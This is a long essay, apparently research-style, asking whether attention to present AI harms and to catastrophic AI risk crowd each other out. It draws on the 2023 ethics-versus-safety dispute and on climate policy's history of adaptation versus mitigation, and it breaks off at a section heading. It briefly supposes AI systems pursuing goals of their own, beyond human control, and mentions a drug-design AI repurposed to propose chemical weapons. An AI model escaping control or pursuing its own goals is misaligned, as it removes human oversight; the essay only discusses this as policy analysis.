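# Does work on present AI harms crowd out or complement work on catastrophic AI risk?

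## The dispute and what crowding out would mean

Work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) falls into two broad kinds. Present-harm work is research, advocacy and regulation on damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, job loss and harm to children. Catastrophic-risk work deals with the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, because people misuse it or because it pursues goals of its own. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, critics have said warnings of catastrophe draw attention, money and legislation away from present harms. Others have replied that the two kinds of work help each other.

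AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, works on present harms. Its staff examined AI companies' safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national ones in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates, as Müller and Spielkamp describe in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The organisation has also investigated the conditions of workers who train AI systems. An example of catastrophic-risk work is a 2022 demonstration in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues repurposed an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites that result in explaining how AI could put mass killing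 within reach of more people. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched with several partners in 2025, supports a different kind of research, on how to make advanced systems act on the goals people give them.

Many writers call the two kinds of work "near-term" and "long-term", but these labels are ambiguous. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that authors used them for four different things: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. An issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, a biased algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations. The ambiguity also leads researchers to misunderstand one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, but his argument didn't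 depend on such AI arriving soon. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts doubted that it would arrive soon.

The label "long-term" has since become less accurate as forecasts have shortened. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that in 2020 the most respected analysis of the question put its median date for transformative AI three decades away, while by 2024 many estimates had fallen to single-digit years. He proposes that people stop saying "long-term" about something that many leading experts think may happen within the decade.

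### The quarrel of 2023

The two research communities are usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and they were on poor terms before the public had heard of either. Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought the names meant nearly the same thing until he began working on safety in 2022 and learned that the two groups "despise each other". Häggström thinks the quip exaggerates the hostility, though by less than he would like.

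Open letters then brought the dispute into the newspapers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It cited the risks of propaganda and lost jobs as well as the loss of control of civilisation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied on AI Snake Oil with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They argued that misinformation, safety and effects on labour were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

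Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had more reason to be annoyed, since the letter cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the full text, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, posted by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), they argued that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group on AI's social consequences,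 said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the focus on hypothetical risks distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn that AI might surpass humans and destroy them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had earlier organised Google staff against a military contract, and she did not remember Hinton helping. She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* that his warnings distract people from the fact that a handful of corporations control the technology and decide whom it serves. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker found it stunning that anyone would not call harms "existential" when they fall hardest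 on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its single sentence called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers did not ask anyone to abandon work on present harms. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage that people around the world already feel, but the widely circulated statement itself does not mention that damage.

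*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks why the industry leaders among the signatories had not shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, spoke of "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. In October Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention.

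The most prominent objection came from the journal *Nature*, in a June editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. *Nature* argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this picture lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other communities are left out.

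Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguish five such objections: that the risks are speculative, and that the warnings divert attention from real harms, are a manoeuvre against regulation, keep people from enjoying AI's benefits, and feed hype. Only the objection about diverted attention is directly a claim of crowding out, and someone could accept it while fully agreeing with the extinction statement.

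The replies have a similar mixture. Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price (2024) expanded the argument in *Big bang, low bar*. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price takes this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. By that standard, *Nature*'s editors could dismiss the worry only if they were nearly certain it was unfounded, which they were not.

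These arguments concern how much attention catastrophic risk deserves. Price offers less on diversion itself. He asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, adds that sound regulation must handle both, and grants that time and money are finite. Sætra and Danaher compare the problem to running a chemical company, where competent managers plan both for this year's spills and for more distant threats to the company's whole way of operating. Brauner and Chan go further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. These are good reasons to think that the two kinds of work can coexist, but planning for both is easier for a company because it has a single management team, which the public lacks.

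### The distraction argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues tried to pin the critics' argument down by writing it out in premises. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so their assessment does not come from wholly outside the dispute. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
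- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future developments.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion that it does distract follows from the premises, so the remaining question is whether they are true.

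For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it did occur. Funding for generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they think the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that it also explains the growth of existential worry. They observe that tobacco and energy executives have long dominated policy debates about their industries, and usually played risks down. They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, and mention that Google's chief executive called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar matters, then vetoed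 the bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

They also doubt the connecting premise, since attention is not always zero-sum, but they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a person worried about bias may want developers to clean a model's training data, while on some accounts of existential risk that cleaning would do nothing to reduce the risk. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported".

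That verdict is fair to the four effects as they state them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A chief executive's embarrassment is poor evidence of how an industry lobbies. Most of the examples show only that present harms received attention in the same years as catastrophic ones. Critics can accept this, because they claim that present harms would otherwise have received more attention.

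### Finite attention and corporate interest

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a better case than the one in the premises because they explain how the diversion would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders must choose what to fund. Attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole public can end up focused on the same thing. Saying that everything should be a priority doesn't help, because calling extinction a global priority means asking for some of the attention that other things now get.

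Their argument covers the content of laws as well as the number. Limits on the open release of models make sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but they could hinder transparency and efforts against monopoly. A researcher who must fill in a questionnaire about existential risk may have less time to check whether a model amplifies social bias. Richards and colleagues conclude that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They do not want catastrophic-risk research to stop, and they say some of it will be useful immediately, such as methods for detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems.

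Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously also find the argument from scarce resources persuasive. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks while resources are tight, but also learn to understand the existential threat.

Attention is finite, but that doesn't determine which topics lose it when another gains. A newspaper that runs more stories about AI catastrophe may drop stories about house prices. It may also drop stories about biased hiring software, which seems more likely when the pool of attention is narrow, such as one technology reporter's week or one committee's calendar. The claim that crowding out is lopsided is also doubtful, because it holds only if work on present harms already addresses the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, and many catastrophic-risk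 researchers deny that it does.

Müller and Spielkamp make a more recent and more careful case that companies profit from talk of distant risks. They argue that worry about superintelligence costs an AI company nothing in the near term, because either the technology remains controllable and profits are safe, or it does not and profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, the company can point to its safety research to avoid questions about harms it might have to pay for. When the extinction statement came out, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson suspected that it was really meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

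A company can gain from a debate it didn't start, even while regulators grow stricter. Swoboda and colleagues argue that frightening the public about one's own product would be a risky way to avoid regulation. That seems right about regulation in general, but a firm might willingly accept a rule about future systems if it displaced a rule about current ones.

Müller and Spielkamp also expect the two kinds of work to clash in practice, though in theory each could inform the other, because some advocates multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people. No present injustice can outweigh the product. This is a serious objection to that style of reasoning, but it does not apply to everyone on the catastrophic-risk side. Häggström still thinks the argument from future generations is valid, but he has lost his enthusiasm for it in public debate because he thinks it is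 enough to say that people now alive may die within years.

### Who asks whom to step back

Häggström found in the literature that calls for the other side to leave the limelight "come overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", though he had expected a symmetrical feud when he began his essay. His exceptions are a snide remark in 2020 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI catastrophe, and a comparison by Hinton, who called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Hinton added that these also "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says his sympathies are with the safety side, and his survey of the literature is informal. Still, the safety side has no obvious counterpart to the long list of critics in 2023.

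This asymmetry in complaints is weak evidence about whether either kind of work actually crowds out the other. People who think extinction by AI is a fantasy lose nothing by asking others to stop talking about it, while people who fear extinction can hardly call discrimination imaginary and have little to gain by arguing over it. In the spring of 2023, catastrophic risk was also getting the front-page coverage, which gave people focused on present harms more to complain about.

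The reverse worry, which receives less discussion, is that present-harm work might absorb effort needed to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky has complained that small modern problems, which obviously would not kill everyone, derailed the work of stopping AI from doing so. Money and talented researchers might go to visible faults because these are easier to measure. Worse, developers might repair a model until it passes every test for offensive or biased output and then treat it as safe, although nobody has learned how to control a much more capable successor. On this view, fixing present harms can make later systems easier to sell. Richards and colleagues claim that present-harm work does not detract from preventing catastrophe. If they are right, the worry is unfounded, but they assert the claim far more than they demonstrate it.

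### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out means that more of one kind of work causes less of the other than there would otherwise have been. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk from AI crowds out attention to present harms. The reverse worry is that attention to present harms crowds out attention to existential risk.

Two kinds of work are complements if more of one causes more of the other or makes it more effective. They are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of adding to the other. For example, if a strict rule on releasing powerful models also kept those models out of the hands of fraudsters, a separate rule on fraud would achieve less. The two rules would be substitutes even if legislators spent no less time on fraud. Complements can still compete for funding. Research on detecting manipulation by AI might make work on both present harms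 and catastrophic risk more effective, while the teams doing that research compete for the same grant.

It also matters whether one measures the absolute level of attention a field receives or its share of the total. Häggström sets out the basic possibilities. If both fields draw on a fixed pool of attention, whatever one gains the other loses. If interest in one field enlarges the pool, some of the increase may go to the other.

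Say that present harms receive 80 of 100 units of attention and catastrophic risk receives 20, and that attention to catastrophic risk then doubles.

| | Whole pool | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Share of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| After, fixed pool | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| After, growing pool | 130 | 40 | 90 | 69% |

In the growing pool, work on present harms increases but its share falls, so an advocate who says it has lost ground and an opponent who says it has gained can both be telling the truth. Present harms keep their level of 80 as long as the pool grows to at least 120, but they would need a pool of 200 to keep their 80% share. A loss of share is therefore easy to find after any surge of interest in catastrophic risk, but it is little evidence that anyone did less about discrimination.

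A rise in the level of attention to present harms does not settle the matter either, because the right comparison is with what would have happened without the warnings of extinction, which nobody observed. Suppose ChatGPT alone would have raised attention from 80 to 100. The 90 in the table would then mean that the warnings reduced it by 10. But if ChatGPT alone would have raised it only to 85, the warnings added 5.

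An effect could appear in five places, and each needs its own comparison. Public concern is the easiest to test, because researchers can randomly assign people to read about extinction or something else and then compare their worries, as later survey experiments did. For money, the effect depends on where a grant would otherwise have gone. A donor who has only ever cared about extinction takes nothing from work on discrimination, but a foundation that divides a fixed technology budget may. For researchers, the effect depends on what the newcomers to catastrophic-risk work would otherwise have studied, and whether people left present-harm work to join them.

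Researchers can hardly run experiments on public bodies or law. They can compare an institute's staff and mandate before and after a change of priorities, or compare the institute with a similar body whose government worried less about catastrophe. For legislation, the most informative cases are bills that competed for the same committee's time, and otherwise similar jurisdictions that heard different amounts about extinction. Before-and-after figures from 2023 alone are not enough for any of the five, because ChatGPT was changing all of them at the same time.

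Climate policy has had a similar dispute for much longer, over mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions to limit warming) and adaptation (reducing the damage from the warming that still occurs). For decades, many people feared that work on adaptation would weaken mitigation efforts.

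## How adaptation was kept out of climate negotiations and came back

In the 1980s, people discussing climate policy treated adaptation as an ordinary option, but within a few years many campaigners for emission cuts disliked any mention of it. "Lifting the taboo on adaptation", a 2007 commentary in *Nature* by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and three colleagues, described the change (text reposted by Peter, 2007, in *Climate Change*). One of the four, Steve Rayner, had earlier compared the campaigners' distaste to the religious right's objection to sex education, that helping people cope with the consequences of a behaviour only encourages it.

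The campaigners worried about risk compensation, in which people take less care to prevent a danger once they think they can manage its effects. Climate writers often call this moral hazard. This worry helped keep adaptation off the agenda, but so did several largely unrelated factors.

### From Rio to Kyoto

At Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, more than 150 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which they still negotiate. Its objective, set out in Article 2, is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. Adaptation appears in that article only as something ecosystems do. Countries should stabilise concentrations soon enough for ecosystems "to adapt naturally", for food production to continue and for economies to keep developing.

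Article 4 also requires all parties to draw up programmes that help them adapt, and rich countries to help particularly vulnerable developing ones with the cost. Yet the negotiators never agreed on what adaptation was. *Coming full circle* (Roberts and Huq, 2015) reports that Australia and New Zealand proposed a definition and a procedure for agreeing on one, but that nobody took up the proposal.

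In 1992 Al Gore, then a US senator and soon to be vice-president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness" and an "arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". In his book *Earth in the Balance*, published that year, he also worried that people would take talk of adaptation as a "soothing message of reassurance" and put off acting, as Larson recalls in *The Adaptation Generation*. Only this worry is a claim of crowding out, because it predicts how the public will behave, whereas the remark about laziness is a moral judgement on people who favour adaptation.

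Researchers neglected adaptation too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, paid it almost no attention in its first two assessment reports, of 1990 and 1996, according to Horstmann's *Framing adaptation to climate change* (2008). In one 1996 report the IPCC weighed the costs and benefits of cutting emissions but discussed only the costs of adapting, as Pielke pointed out in *Misdefining "climate change"* (2005). Michael MacCracken, who ran the US government's global change research programme from 1997 to 2001, told Larson that researchers in those years mostly raised impacts and adaptation to "scare people into mitigation"; few of them studied how people would adapt.

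At the first conference of the convention's parties, in Berlin in 1995, governments agreed to fund adaptation in three stages. Countries would first study who was vulnerable, then build their capacity to respond, and only after that take measures such as insurance. Three years later the parties authorised the preparatory work but added no money for it. Horstmann reports that they never gave the convention's funding body, the Global Environment Facility, explicit guidance on the measures themselves.

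Meanwhile, negotiators concentrated on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for 38 industrialised countries. If all of them complied, their combined emissions would be 5.2% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Pielke (1998), in *Rethinking the Role of Adaptation in Climate Policy*, observed that governments were focused on preventing future impacts by limiting carbon dioxide, and that academics were largely doing the same.

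### Marrakesh, Bali and Paris

In 2001 the IPCC's third report presented clearer evidence that weather patterns were changing. Later that year governments met in Marrakesh and created three funds that could pay for adaptation. One helped the poorest countries list their most urgent needs, and later paid for projects on those lists. Another supported longer-term measures. The third, the Adaptation Fund, was set up under the Kyoto Protocol for concrete projects. Its income came from a 2% levy on the scheme that let rich countries earn credit for emission cuts in poorer ones. *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation at the United Nations Framework* (Singh and Bose, 2018) treats Marrakesh as the first landmark for adaptation. The *Online Climate Change Consultation* by UNISDR, the UN's disaster-reduction agency, also dates adaptation's wider acceptance from that meeting.

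Interest in adaptation then grew quickly. Schipper (2007), *Climate Change Adaptation and Development*, attributes this to growing evidence that the climate was already changing and to frustration that policy had done so little to reduce emissions.

Pielke and his *Nature* co-authors gave three reasons why the taboo on adaptation could not continue. Past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable, and even successful cuts would take decades to have a discernible effect on the climate. Vulnerability was rising for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as rapid population growth along coasts. Developing countries were also demanding help, and in Delhi in 2002 they had put forward a declaration asking for more attention to adaptation.

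The commentary also reversed the usual accusation, arguing that the "political obsession" with reducing climate risk through emission cuts distracted people from larger causes of flooding. In the Philippines, for example, policymakers had begun to acknowledge sea-level rise of one to three millimetres a year but were ignoring groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year and in places by more than ten. Co-author Daniel Sarewitz's university publicised the commentary in an ASU News article, *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, which claimed that building resilience would do more to secure humanity's future than cutting emissions alone.

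In December 2007, at Bali, governments made adaptation a separate pillar of the next round of climate negotiations. Until then they had usually discussed it as part of another topic, such as technology transfer. The following September, Al Gore told *The Economist*, "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention", in an interview that Pielke quotes in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (2008). Gore said he had changed his mind because poor countries are vulnerable and need help. That is a good reason to pay for adaptation even if it does subtract from prevention, but it isn't evidence about whether it does. Pielke welcomed Gore's change of mind, but warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as people counted it as a cost of failing to cut emissions.

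Governments formally gave adaptation the same priority as mitigation at Cancun in 2010. Singh and Bose report that rich countries still went into the 2015 Paris conference wanting national pledges to cover only emissions, and that developing countries defeated them. Singh worked for the charity ActionAid and Bose for the Third World Network, which both campaign on behalf of poorer countries, so this is one side's account of the dispute. The parties set a global goal of strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability in Article 7 of the Paris Agreement. The research institute IIED agrees in its *Pocket guide to adaptation under the UNFCCC* that the parties tried to correct the balance at Paris, but adds that many concepts and measures of adaptation are still not clearly defined.

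### Why adaptation had to wait

Horstmann compiled the reasons for the neglect of adaptation from several earlier histories, including Schipper's and a 1994 article by the adaptation researcher Ian Burton. In her account, the most important tactical reason was the belief that focusing on adaptation would make it harder to build support for emission cuts. A country that raised the subject risked looking undisciplined about its own emissions. Burton added that scientists and activists did not want to seem fatalistic. The word "adaptation" suggested resignation, while "limitation" of emissions suggested that people were fighting the problem.

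Some of the neglect came from optimism. Roberts and Huq think that negotiators in the 1990s naively believed emission cuts would be enough. Pielke traced that belief to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries had phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The ozone problem was scientifically simpler, and fewer actors had to change what they did. Someone who expected the same success with greenhouse gases could have ignored adaptation for that reason alone, without worrying about its effect on public resolve.

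Climate sceptics had their own reason to avoid discussing adaptation, because listing ways to adapt meant admitting that the climate was changing. This doesn't fit the view that sceptics naturally fell back on adaptation, at least in the early negotiations.

Scientific uncertainty explains part of the delay. Uncertainty about local effects was a bigger obstacle to adaptation than to mitigation, because a government needs to know what will happen on a particular coast to plan a sea wall, but not to cut emissions. Industrialised countries also used uncertainty to justify waiting, arguing that money might go to the wrong measures and that nobody could separate human-caused change from natural variation. Yet many of the same governments accepted targets at Kyoto while still unsure how far or how fast emissions needed to fall. Some adaptation also makes sense under any forecast, since people on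 a hurricane coast need strong houses whether or not storms get worse.

Rich countries also feared liability. If one country's emissions contribute to another's floods, paying for flood defences can look like paying damages. During the original negotiations, the Alliance of Small Island States, whose members face rising seas, proposed an insurance fund to compensate countries for the losses. As late as 2004, in Buenos Aires, the United States resisted including the word "insurance" in a decision because it would link extreme weather to climate change. Singh and Bose argue that rich countries avoided even discussing adaptation because they did not want to pay for it. Some large developing countries also held back, apparently because they expected donors to ask for emission commitments in return.

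Oil exporters caused a different problem by arguing that they too would have to adapt, to a world that bought less oil. In effect, they were asking to be compensated for lost sales. Article 4.8 of the convention covers their complaint together with the needs of countries facing drought or rising seas. OPEC, the exporters' organisation, used this joint coverage to make progress on adaptation conditional on progress for its own members. It can hardly have done so for fear that adaptation would weaken emission cuts, since its members stood to lose from those cuts.

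Pielke mostly blames the convention's definition of climate change, which covers only what human alteration of the atmosphere adds to natural variability. The IPCC, by contrast, counts any change in climate, whatever the cause. Pielke asks his students to imagine a world with the same warming and damage, but caused by a slightly brighter sun. People on the coast would still want storm-proof houses and hurricane insurance. But under the convention, the warming would not count as climate change, and its members would have no reason to help.

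Under this definition, if a poor country asked for money for flood protection, the Global Environment Facility could pay only for the share that matched the extra flooding due to greenhouse gases. The country had to calculate that share and find the rest of the money elsewhere. Observers at the 2004 talks reported that this made the fund for the poorest countries "almost inaccessible" in practice. The facility's main trust fund also required global benefits, which are hard to claim for a sea wall that protects one town. Pielke argues that adaptation and mitigation are complements, but that the definition made them look like opposing strategies because adaptation counted only as a cost of failed mitigation.

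It is hard to say how far the narrow definition was a separate cause. Pielke does not try to establish why the negotiators chose it, but he mentions that focusing on greenhouse gases conveniently made climate change a matter for energy policy. The preference for mitigation may therefore have produced the definition. Once the definition was in the treaty, though, it restricted funding whether or not anyone still feared risk compensation. The Marrakesh rules for the poorest countries' fund loosened this restriction somewhat by letting those countries plan for natural variability as well.

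Competition for time also mattered. Singh and Bose say that the Kyoto negotiations took up the years after the convention came into force in 1994, and Schipper (2025) likewise attributes the lag in adaptation policy to the focus on mitigation under the convention and the protocol. This is direct crowding out, and it could have happened even if no delegate believed that adaptation would make people complacent.

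None of these histories measures how much each reason contributed, but the timing suggests that cost and liability were bigger obstacles than the fear that adaptation would weaken emission cuts. If that fear had been the main obstacle, adaptation should have advanced quickly once environmentalists lost it, as even Gore had by 2008. Ten years later, Singh and Bose were still describing fights over who would pay and over whether national pledges should include adaptation at all. The fear probably did the most harm in the 1990s, among campaigners and researchers, and mattered less to the governments that would have had to pay.

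### Emission cuts after adaptation returned

If Gore's original prediction was right, we would expect governments to have done less about emissions once they took up adaptation. They did do too little in the years after Marrakesh. The Kyoto targets were modest, the United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out, and by the IPCC's fourth report in 2007 it was clear that mitigation had not been enough to avoid damage. But the new funds cannot explain why the United States stayed out, because the Senate had already declared in 1997 that it would not accept a treaty that bound rich countries while asking nothing of developing ones.

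The record on mitigation after 2015 is mixed. The Paris Agreement raised the status of adaptation and also made mitigation much broader. Kyoto had set targets only for industrialised countries, but under Paris every party is to submit a pledge, and each new pledge is to go further than the last. However, countries choose their own pledges, and Singh and Bose report that the first round would have led to at least 3°C of warming, against an agreed goal of well below 2°C. In June 2017 the United States announced that it intended to leave the agreement.

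Adaptation may even have helped to secure the wider participation. Horstmann observed in 2008 that progress on mitigation and progress on adaptation already depended on each other in the talks. Developing countries that wanted help with floods and droughts had more reason to sign an agreement that offered it, and rich countries wanted them to sign in order to cut emissions. If so, adaptation and mitigation were complements in bargaining, whatever the effect on public opinion. This account of Paris is plausible, but nobody knows what the parties would have signed without Article 7.

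We can't tell from the order of events whether adaptation harmed mitigation, because slow progress on emissions helped bring adaptation back. Schipper says so directly, and Roberts and Huq give the same account. We should therefore expect a lot of adaptation alongside weak mitigation even if adaptation did no harm.

Over the same years, IPCC reports also gave governments more reason to cut emissions and to adapt. Schimel (2023) points out that the cost of new clean energy has fallen faster than models projected, while the damage from extreme weather has grown faster than expected. Cheaper clean energy makes emissions easier to cut whatever the status of adaptation, so it could hide a harmful effect of accepting adaptation on those cuts or be mistaken for a helpful one. There is also only one global climate treaty, and no comparison group of countries in which adaptation stayed taboo.

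### Was the caution worth it?

There is a respectable case for the early caution about adaptation. In 1992 emission cuts had no binding targets and many opponents, and only cuts could address the cause of climate change. Environmentalists used to say that adapting was like putting out a fire on the *Titanic*, useful but less urgent than changing course. Adaptation also has limits, since money cannot bring back a lost coastline or an extinct species. Even Roberts and Huq, who want much more adaptation, accept that countries must eventually stabilise emissions.

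Opponents of emission cuts did use adaptation in their arguments. In the Fraser Institute's *Shifting climate policy focus*, an analyst who had argued in 1998 that the Kyoto Protocol might do more harm than good complained that adaptation had never had the primacy it deserved. The New Atlantis' *Adapting to Climate Change* (2008) presented the growing interest in adaptation and new technology to American election candidates as a chance to avoid both denying the facts and "economic suicide". A campaigner who read these could reasonably be suspicious, but they show only that people who disliked costly emission cuts also liked adaptation. The Fraser analyst had opposed Kyoto because of its cost, and refusing to discuss adaptation probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

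Pielke, in *LA Times on Adaptation* (2008), called the idea that support for adaptation necessarily means less support for mitigation one of the most "insidious" assumptions in the debate. He is right to reject "necessarily", but those who wanted to keep adaptation out of the negotiations didn't need a claim that strong. If discussing adaptation weakened support for emissions cuts in only a few large emitters, that might have been reason enough to avoid it. Their case is weaker on results, because avoiding the subject achieved so little. Adaptation was at its most marginal in the 1990s, and the negotiations produced a modest protocol that the United States did not join. The outcome might have been worse if adaptation had been discussed freely, but there is no sign of that in the record.

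The first argument against the caution is how little governments did about adaptation in the nine years between Rio and Marrakesh. Even by the Bali meeting, fifteen years after Rio, they had created only three adaptation institutions and one work programme, by Singh and Bose's count. No plausible emission cuts during that time could have spared poor countries the need to prepare. Tom Wigley, a climate scientist, simulated full compliance with Kyoto and found that its effect would be undetectable for many decades. Flood defences and drought plans take years to put in place, so a late start leaves people exposed.

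How much they lost is uncertain. Ending the taboo in 1992 would not have made rich countries willing to pay, and most vulnerability had causes other than greenhouse gases. Pielke calculated from IPCC projections that tropical cyclone damage by 2050 would be 22 to 60 times more sensitive to changes in society, such as population and wealth, than to changes in climate. A reply to him in Grist's *Adaptation redux* agreed that the main reasons were factors such as population growth and bad land-use decisions, with warming adding to the damage at the margins. Governments could have enforced building codes or controlled groundwater pumping without any climate treaty. National governments and development agencies therefore deserve much of the blame for poor preparation, and mitigation campaigners only part of it.

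Even so, the campaigners made a poor decision given what they knew at the time. By the mid-1990s the IPCC had already concluded that some climate change was likely even under the most ambitious emission policies, so there was good evidence that people would have to adapt. Gore and others had no comparable evidence that talking about adaptation would weaken support for emission cuts, and the history of the negotiations doesn't show whether they were right.

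## Whether hearing about adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions

In 1992, Al Gore worried that ordinary people would care less about preventing a warmer climate if they were told they could adapt to it. Researchers began to test this directly only about twenty years later. In these experiments, they give randomly chosen participants information about adaptation and the rest something different, then ask everyone for their views on cutting emissions.

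Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, set out two rival hypotheses. Under risk compensation, which the early campaigners feared, a voter who reads in an article that farmers can buy better irrigation may decide that drought is less of a problem and stop supporting a carbon tax. Under risk salience, the same article makes the danger feel more real, because preparing for drought implies that people expect one, and the voter supports the tax more.

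Risk compensation is a familiar idea in insurance and road safety. People with fire cover may take fewer precautions against fire, and some motorists may drive less carefully once they have to wear a seat belt. The effect is unpredictable even in these fields, so there was never a strong reason to assume it would appear in climate policy.

In an experiment, risk compensation predicts lower support for emission cuts in the group that reads about adaptation, and risk salience predicts higher support.

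What an experiment measures depends on what the comparison group reads. If that group reads nothing about the climate, the experiment measures the whole effect of hearing about adaptation, including the reminder that the climate is changing. If it reads about climate damage without any remedy, the experiment measures the effect of the remedy alone. If it reads about cutting emissions, the experiment shows which article raises support for cuts more. Lower support among people who read about adaptation would not then prove that the adaptation article reduced support, since the other article may have raised it more.

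The average effect can also be zero because some people grow complacent and others grow alarmed, and these reactions cancel out. Several of the experiments therefore compare people who were already worried about the climate with people who were not.

### What surveys can and cannot show

People who support cutting emissions usually support adapting to climate change too. In *Hand in Hand*, Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015) surveyed 616 people in Britain and 309 in Switzerland, though neither sample was representative of its country. Support for mitigation policies and support for adaptation policies correlated at 0.66 in Britain and 0.61 in Switzerland, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Few people seem to see the two as alternatives.

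But these correlations don't show how hearing about adaptation affects support for cutting emissions, because something else could produce both kinds of support. In both countries, for example, people who doubted human-made climate change were less supportive of both mitigation and adaptation. Similarly, careful drivers tend to wear seat belts and keep to the speed limit, but putting on a belt might still make a reckless driver go faster.

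*Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026) used a much better sample of 27,910 people, drawn from representative surveys in nine countries. Respondents supported both goals, and supported specific adaptation policies slightly more than specific mitigation policies. Support for adaptation depended mainly on whether people thought a policy would work, while support for mitigation depended mostly on how noticeable its costs were and how politicised it was. Mitigation could therefore lose support for reasons unrelated to adaptation, such as a rise in fuel taxes. If adaptation was gaining attention at the same time, a survey might make it look responsible for the drop.

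### Experiments on adaptation

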